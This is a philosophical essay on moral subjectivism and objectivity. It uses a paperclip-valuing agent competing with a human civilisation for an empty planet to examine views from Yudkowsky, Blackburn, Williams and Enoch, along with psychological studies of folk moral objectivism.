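In reply to the proposal, Carlsmith argues that Clippy can say all the same things about paperclips. Clippy's word "good" refers rigidly to paperclips, so Clippy can truly say that paperclips would still be good if it had loved joy. On this proposal, you and Clippy are also talking about different properties, so you are not really contradicting each other. Moral Twin Earth raised the same difficulty for the Cornell realists.

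Yudkowsky defended a similar view in a follow-up to his parable. He gave the Pebblesorters their own vocabulary, in which splitting a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 is "p-right". Humans and Pebblesorters can agree that splitting the heap is p-right but not right. Yudkowsky chooses the human perspective, and says he does so because it is right, not because it is human. He uses "good" to mean such things as sentient beings living, being happy and having control over their own lives, rather than "whatever humans favour". He therefore denies being any kind of relativist.

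Many of Yudkowsky's readers thought he was a relativist with a new vocabulary. One pointed out that the argument works just as well if you replace the human terms with the Pebblesorters' terms throughout. Another imagined humans and Pebblesorters fighting a war for the galaxy. The two sides seem to disagree about something, and a mediator would not bring peace by telling them that one is doing what is right and the other what is p-right. Yudkowsky replied that two parties can be in conflict without disagreeing. Natural selection conflicts with our values because it favours whatever spreads genes, however much suffering results, but nobody thinks we could resolve that conflict by arguing with it.

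Yudkowsky has a fair point about the label "relativist". A relativist thinks the truth of "the civilisation is better" varies with the speaker or the culture. Yudkowsky thinks the sentence is simply true, and that a Pebblesorter who understood the English word would have to agree. But his critics are right that the swap works, and he more or less grants this when he says the two species could agree about what is right and what is p-right. He doesn't think this gives him any reason to sort pebbles. He argues that every justification relies on some prior idea of what counts as a justification, so trying to persuade an "ideal philosopher of perfect emptiness" is hopeless. That is a good answer to someone who demands that you justify your values to such an observer, but it does not help an outsider who has values of a third kind and wants to know why he should care about what is right in the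 human sense.

### Rejecting the symmetry claim on moral grounds

The philosopher Simon Blackburn offers a way to reject the symmetry claim without becoming a realist. Blackburn is an expressivist, so he thinks moral judgements express attitudes. His quasi-realism aims to show that expressivists are still entitled to say nearly everything that realists say. One example is "Kicking dogs would be wrong even if everybody approved of it," which sounds like a claim about mind-independent moral facts. Blackburn treats it as an ordinary moral judgement, in which the speaker condemns kicking dogs in every situation, including one where people have come to like it. Someone who rejected the sentence would be saying that cruelty is acceptable if it is popular enough, which is a bad moral view.

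A quasi-realist can treat the argument from symmetry in the same way. Its first premise, that value depends on agents' attitudes, sounds false as a moral claim, since a dog's pain matters because of how it feels to the dog, whatever anyone thinks about it. Its conclusion is that nothing favours either side, but a billion happy lives favour the civilisation. Denying this would express indifference to those lives, and you are not indifferent to them. Ronald Dworkin, who was not an expressivist, made a related argument in 1996. He held that sceptics who claim to judge morality from outside, and say that no moral claim is true, are in fact taking a moral position.

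The subjectivist can reply that he was describing what the world contains, not making a moral claim. He meant that if we leave out everyone's attitudes, no fact ranks the two futures. Blackburn does not believe in such facts either. But then nothing follows from the symmetry claim about whom to support. It seems to be a reason for neutrality only when people take "nothing favours either side" as a moral verdict, and you can reject that verdict.

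Expressivists can also say that Clippy is mistaken. Gibbard, who invented the coherent Caligula, also developed a form of expressivism on which judgements about what to do express plans. Kurth's *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* explains how, on Gibbard's view, a person can be mistaken through no fault of his own. If you relied on advice from someone you trusted, I can agree that your plan makes sense and still insist that it is incorrect because you picked a bad adviser. Steve Daskal has argued that Gibbard's account of such mistakes has significant limitations, and Kurth refines the account to show that expressivists can have a fairly robust kind of objectivity. You might likewise grant that Clippy's plan makes perfect sense given what it wants and still call the plan incorrect. But someone who took bad advice could find that out and regret it, whereas Clippy has nothing to find out,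 so when you call it mistaken, you are mainly rejecting its plan.

Andy Egan raised a more serious problem in 2007. Blackburn holds, roughly, that when I worry that my moral views might be wrong, I am worrying that I would give them up if I improved my outlook, for example by becoming better informed or more sympathetic. Egan argued that this leaves me unable to doubt any view that would survive every such improvement. I can still think that other people's equally stable views are wrong, so I seem to have a guarantee against error that I deny to everyone else. Blackburn disputes this. If Egan is right, the problem is especially bad on the planet, where both sides' values would survive any amount of reflection. You could be certain that you were not mistaken and that Clippy was, and a quasi-realist Clippy could be just as certain of the opposite.

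So quasi-realism lets you keep your values when someone argues against them from a theory about what values are. An observer who already cares about happy lives can also use it to defend taking your side. But it shows an observer who cares about neither happy lives nor paperclips only that you and the agent that values paperclips are each entitled to go on condemning the other.

### Williams on the cosmic point of view

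Williams came to doubt that there was any outside view of human values. In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published after his death, he discusses people who feel that human activities are absurd because the universe is so large and we are so small. He argues that they confuse the thought that our activities fail some test of cosmic significance with the thought that there is no such test. If there is no cosmic point of view, our lives can't be unimportant from it. They can only be important or unimportant from a point of view that somebody has, such as ours.

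People can fall into the same confusion about the planet if they read Carlsmith's remark that the universe isn't "rooting" for either of you as a verdict that the two sides are equal. If Williams is right, there is no such verdict, for or against you, and you can prefer the civilisation without one.

Williams was mainly answering philosophers who think that giving human beings special consideration because they are human is a prejudice, like racism. They think we need a better reason than "she's a human being". Williams replied that we already treat this as a reason. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking what else is true of them. We need not believe that humans matter more to the universe, only that they matter more to us. His opponents usually propose some other test, such as self-awareness, and he asked why self-awareness should count.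 If their answer is that we value it, the same is true of human beings. If their answer is that it is simply better for the world to contain self-aware creatures, they are relying on the cosmic point of view again.

A racist might say that members of his race matter more to him. Williams thought racism worked differently in practice. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false and self-serving claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas our concern for human beings does not depend on such claims. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that racists only happened to argue this way and could simply have declared their loyalty without giving reasons. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices actually work and never said that they had to work that way. That is a fair account of what Williams meant, but Savulescu's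 imaginary racist still needs an answer. Williams could condemn him only on the ordinary human grounds that most of us would use.

Williams also attacked the idea that an impartial observer, who would feel all the suffering in the world as vividly as we feel our own, could correct our sympathies. He thought that feeling all this would be an "unendurable nightmare", and that anyone who really did so would want to annihilate the planet. Savulescu and the utilitarian Peter Singer both answered that Williams had imagined an observer who counts suffering and ignores happiness, which is not what most utilitarians have in mind. Grau defends Williams by arguing that the suffering would overwhelm any sane person, however much joy came with it, and that we should therefore hesitate to let such an observer tell us how to live. But an observer might be too distressed to think clearly even if the world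 contained far more good than bad. His distress would make him a poor guide without showing that an impartial comparison of the two futures is impossible.

At the end of the essay, Williams considers creatures who, like Clippy but unlike other animals, could argue with us. If hostile aliens came to eat us, he thought, it would be crazy to debate whether they had a right to. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacks him is in the right and so is he when he strikes it down: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." Stirner seems to accept the symmetry claim and fight anyway. But his remark is about self-defence, whereas on the empty planet you and Clippy both want something that neither of you has yet.

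Williams found benevolent aliens harder to deal with. Suppose they are fair-minded, know our history well, and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Some humans would resist out of loyalty to their species. Others think such loyalty is a prejudice and that the correct moral principles are the same for all rational beings. Williams did not see how people with the second view could be sure the aliens were wrong. At that point, he thought, the only question left was "Which side are you on?"

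In a 2009 reply that Grau quotes, Singer called it fantastic to suppose that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could decide that humanity had to be removed. But if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thought we should resist the instinct to back our own tribe and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Savulescu suggested that people might still be justified in resisting out of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether his opponents could defend resistance on moral grounds.

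Singer's answer is strong in the case Williams described. The aliens want to prevent injustice and misery, and humans care about that too, so the aliens can appeal to values we already have. Clippy can't make such an appeal. Singer would presumably choose a flourishing civilisation over a planet of paperclips as readily as Williams would, since the paperclips would make nobody happy. They would differ over what to tell an observer who was neither human nor moved by happiness. Williams could ask the observer which side he was on, but would have nothing to add if he chose Clippy's. Singer could tell him that he had chosen the wrong side, but this would only express Singer's own values unless there is a fact about which side is right.

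## The intuition that one side is right

Many people feel sure that there is a fact about which side is right, and they feel surest when they think about cruelty. Carlsmith, who finds subjectivism fairly plausible, describes a case that troubles him. Some bored men decide one night to rough up a homeless man for fun. They find him in the nearby alley where he sleeps, thin and shivering on a piece of cardboard. When he tries to run, they push him down, kick him in the ribs and spine, and beat him with a plastic crate. A passer-by who sees this wants to look them in the eye and tell them to stop.

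Carlsmith imagines that, as the passer-by, he would feel he was speaking for something much older than himself, which did not depend on his will or the men's. He would not feel that he was telling them what he or their victim wanted, or warning them that they would regret the beating if they understood themselves better. He admits that other people may experience the moment differently. He thinks non-naturalist realism is probably false, but he sometimes imagines someone far wiser telling him that it is true, and asking whether part of him had always known.

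### What is in the word "Stop"

The passer-by believes that the men are hurting someone who has done nothing to them, and that they are mistaken if they think this is all right. He also believes that the beating would be wrong even if everyone, including him, approved of it, and that he is entitled to order the men to stop, not just advise them to.

A person can accept some of these beliefs and reject others. A subjectivist can see as clearly as anyone that the man on the ground is in pain. A relativist might say that the men are mistaken by the standards of their own society, and deny that there are any further standards. A timid believer in objective morality might be certain that the men are doing wrong and still think that he has no right to give them orders.

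The belief about harm does not apply to the empty planet, because there is no victim. If Clippy landed on a planet with a village on it and began melting down the villagers for their iron, most people would react much as they do to the alley. If Clippy instead reached an empty planet long before you did, and you arrived to find it covered in paperclips, you might think it a dreadful waste, but you would probably not feel the passer-by's anger. Much of the force of the alley case therefore seems to come from the victim, and observers should be wary of relying on their reaction to the alley when they judge the planet.

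The order to stop may not carry over to the planet either, since being right does not by itself give anyone moral authority. The other two beliefs might. Someone looking at the planet can still think that a civilisation would be better than a heap of wire, that Clippy is mistaken if it thinks otherwise, and that this would be true whatever anyone thought. This is a calmer judgement than the one in the alley, but it may still be a judgement that one side is objectively right.

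### Enoch's three tests

In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch proposes three tests for whether we treat a subject as objective, meaning that its truths don't depend on what we think or feel about them. The first uses a joke borrowed from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A child says he is glad that he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the child's only reason to avoid spinach is that he dislikes it, and he would lose that reason if he came to like it. It isn't funny when a woman says she is glad that she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would have believed that the earth was the centre of the universe, and it isn't. It also isn't funny when a man says he is glad that he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. Enoch concludes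 that we treat morality as objective, as we do astronomy, and not as a matter of taste.

A version for the planet might go: "I'm glad nobody built me like Clippy, because I would have covered the place in paperclips, and that would have been a terrible waste." Few people would laugh, so the civilisation seems to pass. But Clippy can pass too. It could be glad that nobody built it to love staples, because then it would have made staples and there would now be fewer paperclips. That remark makes sense for an agent that wants paperclips, even if paperclips have no objective worth.

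The child sounds silly because he only wants to avoid an unpleasant taste. People who care about how the world goes can make the same kind of remark without sounding silly. A woman who wants her late father's orchard to survive can be glad that she never came to hate the place, because she would then have sold it to a developer. Her remark isn't funny, and we don't have to believe that the orchard matters to anyone else to see that. Enoch could fairly answer that your remark about Clippy ends with a claim about waste, while Clippy's ends with a count of paperclips. But we can't detect that difference from the fact that neither remark is funny. A subjectivist can explain that fact by pointing out that both of you care about things other than your own enjoyment.

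Enoch's next test is what disagreement feels like. Arguing about whether dark chocolate is better than milk chocolate feels like exchanging preferences, while arguing about whether human activity contributes to global warming feels like trying to find out what is already true. Enoch says that arguing about abortion feels to him exactly like arguing about global warming, and he predicts that his readers will feel the same. He finds the same difference when nobody disagrees. Someone choosing chocolate asks herself what she likes, but someone wondering whether to have an abortion seems to be asking about something other than her own preferences.

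If you argued with another human about whether to settle the planet or leave it bare, you would probably feel that one of you was missing something. It is hard to imagine the same argument with Clippy, because you and Clippy already know every non-moral fact and have considered every argument. Clippy may not claim that paperclips are good. It may simply want them. And you would never seriously wonder whether paperclips might be the better choice.

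Enoch also tells his readers to imagine being in the argument themselves rather than watching two other people have it. That is reasonable if the aim is to discover what our own moral thinking assumes. But an observer who belongs to neither side is in the position Enoch asks us not to imagine. To that observer, two parties who each feel they are tracking an objective truth look the same, whether or not one of them is.

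The last test is to consider what would have been true if our beliefs and practices had been different. Top hats would not be out of fashion if everyone wore them, but smoking would still cause cancer if everyone thought it harmless. Enoch thinks discrimination against women is like smoking in this respect. It would be just as wrong in a society that wholly approved of it, which is why we would want such a society to change.

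We can apply this test to the planet case by imagining a universe in which every mind that ever exists wants only paperclips, and asking whether a civilisation would still have been a better use of the planet. Many people will say yes, though perhaps more slowly than they did about discrimination, because Enoch's sexist society includes women whose lives go badly while everyone approves, whereas nobody is ever born in the universe of Clippies who could miss the civilisation. Saying yes doesn't show that someone is a realist, because a quasi-realist like Blackburn would say yes too.

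### What the tests leave open

Enoch says his three tests show that moral talk aspires to objectivity, but not that it succeeds. He invites readers to apply the same tests to religion. A devout Catholic may be glad of her upbringing because it taught her the truth, may feel that she and an atheist disagree about a fact, and may hold that the doctrines of the Church would be true even if she stopped believing them. Her religion would then pass all three tests, even if God does not exist.

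He thinks the result matters anyway. If moral claims are meant to be objective, then anyone who makes them is already committed to objective moral truths and needs a very strong reason to give up that commitment. Several other realists argue that because morality seems objective to ordinary people, we should presume it is until someone shows otherwise. An observer on the planet might use this presumption to shift the burden of proof onto anyone who denies that the civilisation is really better.

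The presumption depends on how morality seems to people in general, and philosophers cannot settle that by consulting their own feelings. Psychologists have been asking people about it for more than twenty years.

### How objective people think morality is

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton students 26 statements. Some were factual (Boston is further north than Los Angeles), some ethical (robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad), some about social convention (it is wrong to wear pyjamas to a seminar) and some about taste (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton). The students marked each statement as true, false or an opinion. The experimenter then picked five statements on which a student had a strong view, said that someone else had disagreed, and asked whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether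 it was possible that neither the student nor the other person was mistaken.

Students scored 3 for a statement if they treated it as true or false and thought that one party had to be mistaken. They scored 1 if they called it an opinion and thought that neither party had to be mistaken, and 2 if their answers were mixed. The averages were 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for ethics, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste. In a second experiment with 76 people, nearly all Princeton students, Goodwin and Darley asked whether there could be a correct answer, instead of asking whether the statement was true, false or an opinion. Ethical statements now scored 2.60, close to the 2.70 for facts, and 70% of the answers about ethics scored 3.

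These results seem to support Enoch's prediction, but answers varied widely between issues and between students. In the first experiment, 61% of students called the statement about bank robbery true, while only 2% said the same of a statement that abortion is permissible, even though students on average mildly agreed with it. Only 13 of the 50 students put all eight ethical statements they rated in the same category. Goodwin and Darley asked about disagreement only where a student already felt strongly, so the 70% figure covers the issues on which people are most likely to call a dissenter mistaken.

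Pölzler (2016), in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, argued that this study and three other early ones had all found pluralism, in which the same person treats some moral issues as objective and others as not. A later review, *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, makes a similar point with Goodwin and Darley's figures. In almost 30% of the answers about disagreement, and almost half of those about whether a statement could be true, participants chose the option that the researchers had taken as a sign of subjectivism.

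*Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) reports that younger people regard ethical statements as less objective than older people do, so studies of students may underestimate how objective the wider public thinks morality is.

### Aliens who care only about pentagons

In Goodwin and Darley's experiments, the person who disagreed was another participant. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected in *Folk Moral Relativism* that this had shaped the results. They compared morality to the seasons. If two people argue about whether January is a winter month, we assume one of them is wrong until we learn that one lives in New York and the other in Sydney. Similarly, people might be less sure that one side of a moral disagreement must be wrong if the two sides were different enough.

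"Folk Moral Relativism" (2011) reports six studies of this idea. In the first, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about two crimes. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. Each student imagined a classmate who thought these acts wrong and someone else who thought them permissible. For some students, that other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their own college. For others, he belonged to the Mamilons, an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon. For the rest, he was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two opinions had to be wrong.

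The Pentar differs from Clippy only in its choice of shape, and the students did not, on the whole, think that a disagreement with it required anyone to be wrong. Their average agreement that someone must be wrong was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar, the last of which is below the midpoint of the scale. But opinions about the Pentar varied widely, so many students must have firmly believed that someone was wrong.

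Sarkissian and colleagues used their other studies to test several possible explanations:

- **American politeness.** Students might think it rude to condemn other cultures. But 151 students in Singapore showed the same pattern, though more weakly.
- **An unconsidered reaction.** People often drop a bias when they see the cases next to each other. But 61 students in South Carolina who read about all three dissenters still gave them different ratings.
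- **Who committed the crime.** It made little difference overall whether the criminal was American or Algerian. The identity of the person judging him mattered much more.
- **A general relativism about truth.** Students at Duke University firmly agreed (5.5) that someone had to be wrong if a classmate and a Mamilon disagreed about whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter. When the two disagreed about a theft from the Red Cross or a broken promise to a sick child's mother, agreement was only 3.3.
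- **Excusing the dissenter.** Students might have meant only that the Mamilon had good reasons for his view. But when the question was whether one of the two beliefs had to be incorrect, agreement about the moral cases was still low, at 2.9.

The comparison with Napoleon is especially awkward for Enoch, because if people treated morality as they treat history, it should not matter how strange their opponent is.

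### Does the alien know what stabbing is?

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that the participants had misunderstood the disagreement. A participant told that a Pentar finds the stabbing permissible may assume that the Pentar doesn't know people mind being stabbed, or that the Mamilon is thinking of a ritual the victim agreed to. The two parties would then be judging different acts, and each could be right about the act they have in mind without morality being relative.

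They repeated the original experiment with 615 American adults recruited online and found the same downward slope. When asked about their assumptions, participants tended to doubt that the alien understood the victim did not want to be stabbed, and those who assumed more understanding were more likely to say that someone had to be mistaken. But these assumptions did not account for the whole effect. When they controlled for two of them, agreement that someone had to be mistaken was still about 1.1 points lower for the alien than for the fellow American.

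Sousa and colleagues then rewrote the stories to make clear that the child was healthy and the passer-by was innocent and unwilling. They also replaced the rating scale with three answers to choose from: only the human who condemns the act is correct, both parties are correct, or there is no truth of the matter. A clear majority now sided with the human against the Mamilon, but only 53% sided with the human against the alien.

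| Experiment | Dissenter is a fellow student | Dissenter is from an isolated tribe | Dissenter is an alien |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarkissian and colleagues, first study (average agreement, 1 to 7, that someone must be wrong) | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Sarkissian and colleagues, all three cases side by side (same scale) | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Sousa and colleagues, repeat of the original (same scale) | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
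| Sousa and colleagues, clearer stories (share saying only the human who condemns the act is correct) | 82% | 74% | 53% |

In a further experiment with 238 people, Sousa and colleagues varied what the alien could feel and understand. Among participants who read about an alien that feels love, pleasure and pain as we do and understands that human beings hate being stabbed, 74% said that only the human was correct. When the alien felt none of these things but still understood that stabbing hurts people, the figure was 70%. It fell to 48% when the alien had neither these feelings nor this understanding.

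Clippy knows all the non-moral facts, so it most resembles the alien that understands without feeling. Responses to that alien are the best evidence that people would go on calling Clippy mistaken, but this evidence has two weaknesses. First, the share who said that both parties were correct rose from 6% to 23% when the alien lost its feelings, even though it still understood. (Fewer people said that there was no truth of the matter, so the total for the two answers hardly changed.) Second, the description no longer mentioned pentagons, so the alien lacked a strange purpose, which is the most important thing about Clippy. No participant was told both about the pentagons and that the alien understood pain.

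### Injustice and waste

Every dissenter in these experiments was judging a crime with a victim. Sousa and colleagues think the victim is essential, because on their account people regard a harmful act as objectively wrong when they see it as unjust. They tested this with stories about a Mamilon named Baako, whose tribe approves of what he does. In one version, he suffocates his healthy child because he finds the child ugly. In another, the child has a deadly, contagious disease and will almost certainly not recover. When the child was healthy, 92% of participants agreed with an outsider who says that Baako's act is wrong independently of any culture's norms, but only 37% agreed when the child was dying. How unjust participants thought an act was predicted their answers well, but how much pain they thought it caused did not.

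Those outside the 37% were not necessarily subjectivists about killing a dying child, since many of them may have thought it was objectively permissible. The experiment does suggest that people's confidence in objective wrongness goes together with their sense that somebody has suffered an injustice. On the empty planet, it is hard to say who that would be. If people see the paperclips as a waste rather than an injustice, we can infer little about how they would judge Clippy's plan from the high figures for stabbings and murdered children.

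### When people have time to think

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, raised a more general doubt about the experiments. Suppose two Americans disagree about cheating on a spouse, and a participant says one of them must be wrong. Researchers had usually counted this as a realist answer. But someone who thinks each culture makes its own moral truths would give the same answer, since the two Americans share a culture. Participants may also be answering a different question from the one researchers meant to ask. A person who says only the human is right about the stabbing may simply be condemning the stabbing. Sousa and colleagues' results are open to this second worry.

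Pölzler and Wright designed a survey to avoid such confusions. They explained how a moral judgement differs from a claim about the nature of morality, and tested whether participants understood. Participants then chose between theories, metaphors and comparisons, such as whether morality is more like science, religion, social convention or personal taste. They also interpreted disagreements about particular issues. Anyone who said that one party had to be wrong got a second version, in which the two parties came from different cultures and each culture supported its own member's view.

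Pölzler and Wright surveyed 172 people and kept the 117 who had paid enough attention. These participants' answers were anti-realist 77% of the time on the abstract questions and 89% of the time on the particular issues. Half of the participants consistently gave anti-realist answers, and none consistently gave realist ones. Their most common answer was that moral truth depends on the individual or the culture. Pölzler and Wright also rescored the answers about particular issues the way earlier studies had, counting participants as realist whenever they said that one of two people from the same culture had to be wrong. This raised the realist share from 11% to 40%, so much of the realism in earlier studies may have come from the scoring.

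Their own figures probably err in the other direction, toward anti-realism. The survey usually offered four anti-realist answers and only two realist ones, which would tilt the results if some people picked at random. It left out extreme cases such as murder and rape, on which people are most inclined to be objectivists. The participants were Americans who had just had a lesson in metaethics. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge all these limits but still conclude that if popular opinion creates a presumption at all, it favours anti-realism.

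Enoch and other realists can reply that they are describing what our moral practice takes for granted, not predicting the result of a poll. People may be poor at describing those assumptions, much as fluent speakers are often poor at stating the rules of grammar. Someone who ticks "morality is like social convention" may still argue about abortion as though there were a fact at stake. Pölzler and Wright answer that people may have no definite view about anything so abstract until they reflect on it. The realists' reply has some force for ordinary moral life but less for the planet, because nobody has had to live or argue with a paperclip maximiser, so there is no settled practice whose assumptions a philosopher could uncover.

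### How far the intuition reaches

The research reviewed by Moss (2025) suggests that people consider some moral issues objective and others not, that they disagree about which ones are, and that their answers change with factors such as the social distance between the parties. Recent work has therefore not returned to the simple picture of ordinary people as objectivists. Nearly everyone in these experiments condemned the stabbing, but they disagreed about whether a person, or a Pentar, who failed to condemn it was mistaken.

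The intuition seems to weaken as minds grow more alien, though it may not weaken steadily, and how much it weakens depends on what people believe the alien understands. The experiments in *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020) suggest that people who deny that moral claims are universally true still regard highly unusual moral positions as mistaken. Clippy's position is the most unusual possible by human standards, so such people might be expected to condemn it. But a Pentar that thinks only of pentagons is normal for a Pentar, and people may be comparing each party with others of its kind.

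A realist need not be troubled if people become less certain about aliens. Many people find it hard to blame an agent that could never have seen things differently, and they may move from thinking "it couldn't help it" to thinking "it isn't wrong". A subjectivist will say that people were relying on shared human values all along, and notice this only when they meet someone who doesn't share them. Both explanations fit the results, but the results make it risky for a realist to base his case about the planet on what everyone can supposedly see. The Pentar cases are the closest the experiments come to the planet, but even in those a human being had stabbed a stranger or killed a child, and the alien only had to give an opinion about it. If there were no victim and the alien wanted something for itself, an observer could still expect almost every human being to prefer the civilisation, but he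 could not expect them all to agree that Clippy is making a mistake.

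## Enoch's argument from compromise

Enoch has another argument for objectivity, based on how people should treat one another when they disagree. It does not depend on how morality feels to people or on how many of them think it is objective. In chapter 2 of *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), he argues that if moral judgements only reported what people want, we would have to compromise in cases where we clearly need not. *How Objectivity Matters* (2010) contains an earlier version of the argument. If it works, anyone who thinks your fight with Clippy is just a conflict between what each of you wants may have to say that you should toss a coin to decide what happens to the planet.

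### Tennis, bombs and dogs

Two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one would rather play tennis and the other would rather see a film. Enoch thinks that they should toss a coin, take turns or find some other even-handed solution, and that it would be wrong for either to insist. In his interview with Marshall, *shameless realism goes robust*, he imagined two people who can afford only one scoop of ice cream. If one prefers chocolate and the other vanilla, perhaps they should order strawberry, which both like second best.

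Disagreements about facts are different. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch’s Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, illustrate Enoch's point with two people trying to defuse a bomb. One correctly thinks they should cut the red wire. The other wants to cut the blue wire, which would set the bomb off. Nobody would advise them to toss a coin. The person who is right is allowed to insist on the red wire, and perhaps required to.

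Now suppose that two people have to choose between two ways of testing a new drug, and the cheaper way would cause dogs serious pain. One thinks this pain matters morally, and the other disagrees. Enoch holds that the first person may stand her ground, as she could if they were arguing about the wires, and need not agree to let a coin toss decide whether to hurt the dogs.

Enoch's principle of Impartiality applies to the two friends. Under this principle, people whose conflict arises from mere preferences should step back from them and look for an impartial, egalitarian solution, and each should admit that standing his ground would be morally wrong. A mere preference is a want that its holder does not think rests on a moral judgement.

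### The reductio

Enoch uses this principle against a view that he calls Caricaturized Subjectivism. On this view, moral judgements report simple preferences, exactly on a par with a preference for tennis or a film. A woman who says that hurting dogs is wrong is just reporting that she would rather people didn't hurt them. Enoch assumes that the view is true and derives a contradiction:

1. Caricaturized Subjectivism is true.
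2. If it is true, moral conflicts are only conflicts between mere preferences.
3. So moral conflicts are only conflicts between mere preferences.
4. Conflicts between mere preferences call for an impartial solution, and it is wrong to stand one's ground in them (Impartiality).
5. So moral conflicts call for an impartial solution, and it is wrong to stand one's ground in them.
6. But in many moral conflicts no impartial solution is called for, and one may stand one's ground, or even ought to.
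7. So Caricaturized Subjectivism is false.

Steps 4 and 6 are moral claims, which is unusual in an argument about the nature of morality. Faraci (2012), in *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, points out that error theorists cannot accept these premises because they think all moral claims are false. Yet error theorists agree with Enoch that moral claims are meant to be objective, and Enoch considers their view the best alternative to his own. A subjectivist could also give up step 6. The teaching handout *Robust realism* (2026) notes that a determined anti-realist may revise her moral commitments to fit her theory of morality. But she would then have to settle disagreements about torturing dogs by tossing a coin, and most people would rather give up the theory.

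Enoch thinks that a theory about what morality is can tell us how to behave, though some philosophers disagree. In an appendix to *How Objectivity Matters*, he argues that metaethics is not morally neutral in at least one sense of the word. Jeremy Fantl had raised the same issue in 2006 with cases in which people use force. Most of us think we may use violence to stop someone who is about to cause great suffering. Fantl argued that such violence seems inappropriate for someone who believes subjectivism is true.

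These moral consequences are the main reason Enoch cares about objectivity. In his book, he admits that he would no longer care whether robust realism was true if denying objectivity had no objectionable moral consequences and people could deliberate about what to do without assuming that there are irreducibly normative truths (quoted in Mancuso 2017, *Enoch’s “Taking-Morality-Seriously Thought” Unpacked and at Work in the Argument from Impartiality*).

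People sometimes object that moral realism makes its believers intolerant. *Objetividad moral sin realismo robusto* (Moreso 2015) translates a passage in which Enoch replies that this objection is confused but contains something right, namely that standing one's ground is harder to justify if morality is not objective. Enoch counts this as an advantage of objectivism, because he thinks we are often right to stand our ground.

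### From the caricature to real theories

Enoch concedes that nobody holds Caricaturized Subjectivism. Real subjectivists usually say that concern for dogs is a different sort of attitude from a liking for tennis, in which case step 2 fails. Enoch replies that they must then explain why people should compromise about tennis but need not compromise about cruelty, since they accept both claims.

An objectivist can say that the disagreement about the dogs, like the disagreement about the wires, concerns a fact. A subjectivist thinks that the conflicts about tennis and the dogs are both clashes between attitudes. She can say that moral attitudes are special, but Enoch objects that this is ad hoc, because her only reason for saying it seems to be that it gives the right answer.

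Enoch compares two people who think it is wrong to eat beef but permissible to eat shrimp. The first finds it intuitive that cows matter morally and shrimp don't. The second says that cows, unlike shrimp, have a central nervous system and can feel pain, and that it is wrong to kill and eat creatures that can feel pain. The second person explains the distinction that the first only repeats. Enoch thinks the subjectivist is like the first person, and that her theory therefore loses what he calls "plausibility points", though this doesn't show that it is false.

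According to Mancuso, Enoch exempts two kinds of theory that explain morality by people's responses: those that appeal to responses all agents necessarily share, and those that appeal to rational responses. So the argument does not threaten a Kantian who thinks that being an agent at all commits Caligula to morality. A subjectivist like Sharon Street is more vulnerable to it, because she thinks two perfectly coherent agents can have opposite values, as you and Clippy do.

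Naturalist realists can use the argument too. They think there are moral facts, so they can explain as easily as Enoch can why people may stand their ground about dogs. Enoch is therefore arguing here for the objectivity of morality, and he needs other arguments to show that moral facts are irreducible.

Enoch also targets expressivists, which several critics think is a mistake. Sepielli, reviewing Enoch's book *Taking Morality Seriously*, points out that expressivists don't have to think that our feelings make anything wrong. Like Simon Blackburn, they can say that hurting a dog is wrong because of what it does to the dog. Faraci complains that Enoch's case against quasi-realists like Blackburn has "a bit of a foot-stomping feel", because Enoch mostly just insists that they cannot have the objectivity they claim.

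In *On Standing One's Ground*, Sinclair (2014) defends expressivism with a promising analogy to political disputes. A woman who campaigns to abolish the death penalty wants it abolished for everyone, including the people who support it, and she cannot pursue that aim by giving way whenever someone disagrees. So she does not treat her opponents' support for the death penalty as a taste that she should accommodate half the time. We can understand why without settling whether there are objective political facts.

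### When preferences don't call for compromise

Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, question whether people generally ought to compromise over their preferences. A man who owns two watches does not owe one to a stranger who has none and wants both. If you want Brussels sprouts for dinner and I want you to eat dog food, you need not mix a little dog food into the sprouts.

Enoch had already allowed that Impartiality has exceptions. He says that it may hold only in exceptional cases, and that he has no account of when it holds. But he needs to explain why the two friends should compromise while the owner of the watches need not, and Manne and Sobel discuss two explanations he has offered them.

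One explanation is that people have to compromise only when they have good reason to coordinate. Each of the two friends would rather spend the afternoon together on the activity they like less than spend it apart, whereas the man with the watches has no reason to reach any agreement with the stranger. Manne and Sobel agree that compromise is usually right when people need to coordinate. But most conflicts of preference don't involve that need, so Enoch has compared the moral cases with only a small and unusual group of conflicts. The argument about the dogs may differ from the argument about tennis but still resemble the conflict over the watches.

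The need to coordinate may also explain the duty to compromise, without appeal to Impartiality. A friend who insists on tennis might ruin the afternoon for both of them, and may damage the friendship. Enoch tries to remove these complications by imagining that one friend can dictate the plan, or that the other is too forgetful to hold a grudge. Manne and Sobel reply that these versions add new complications, because it isn't nice to order your friends about or take advantage of their bad memories.

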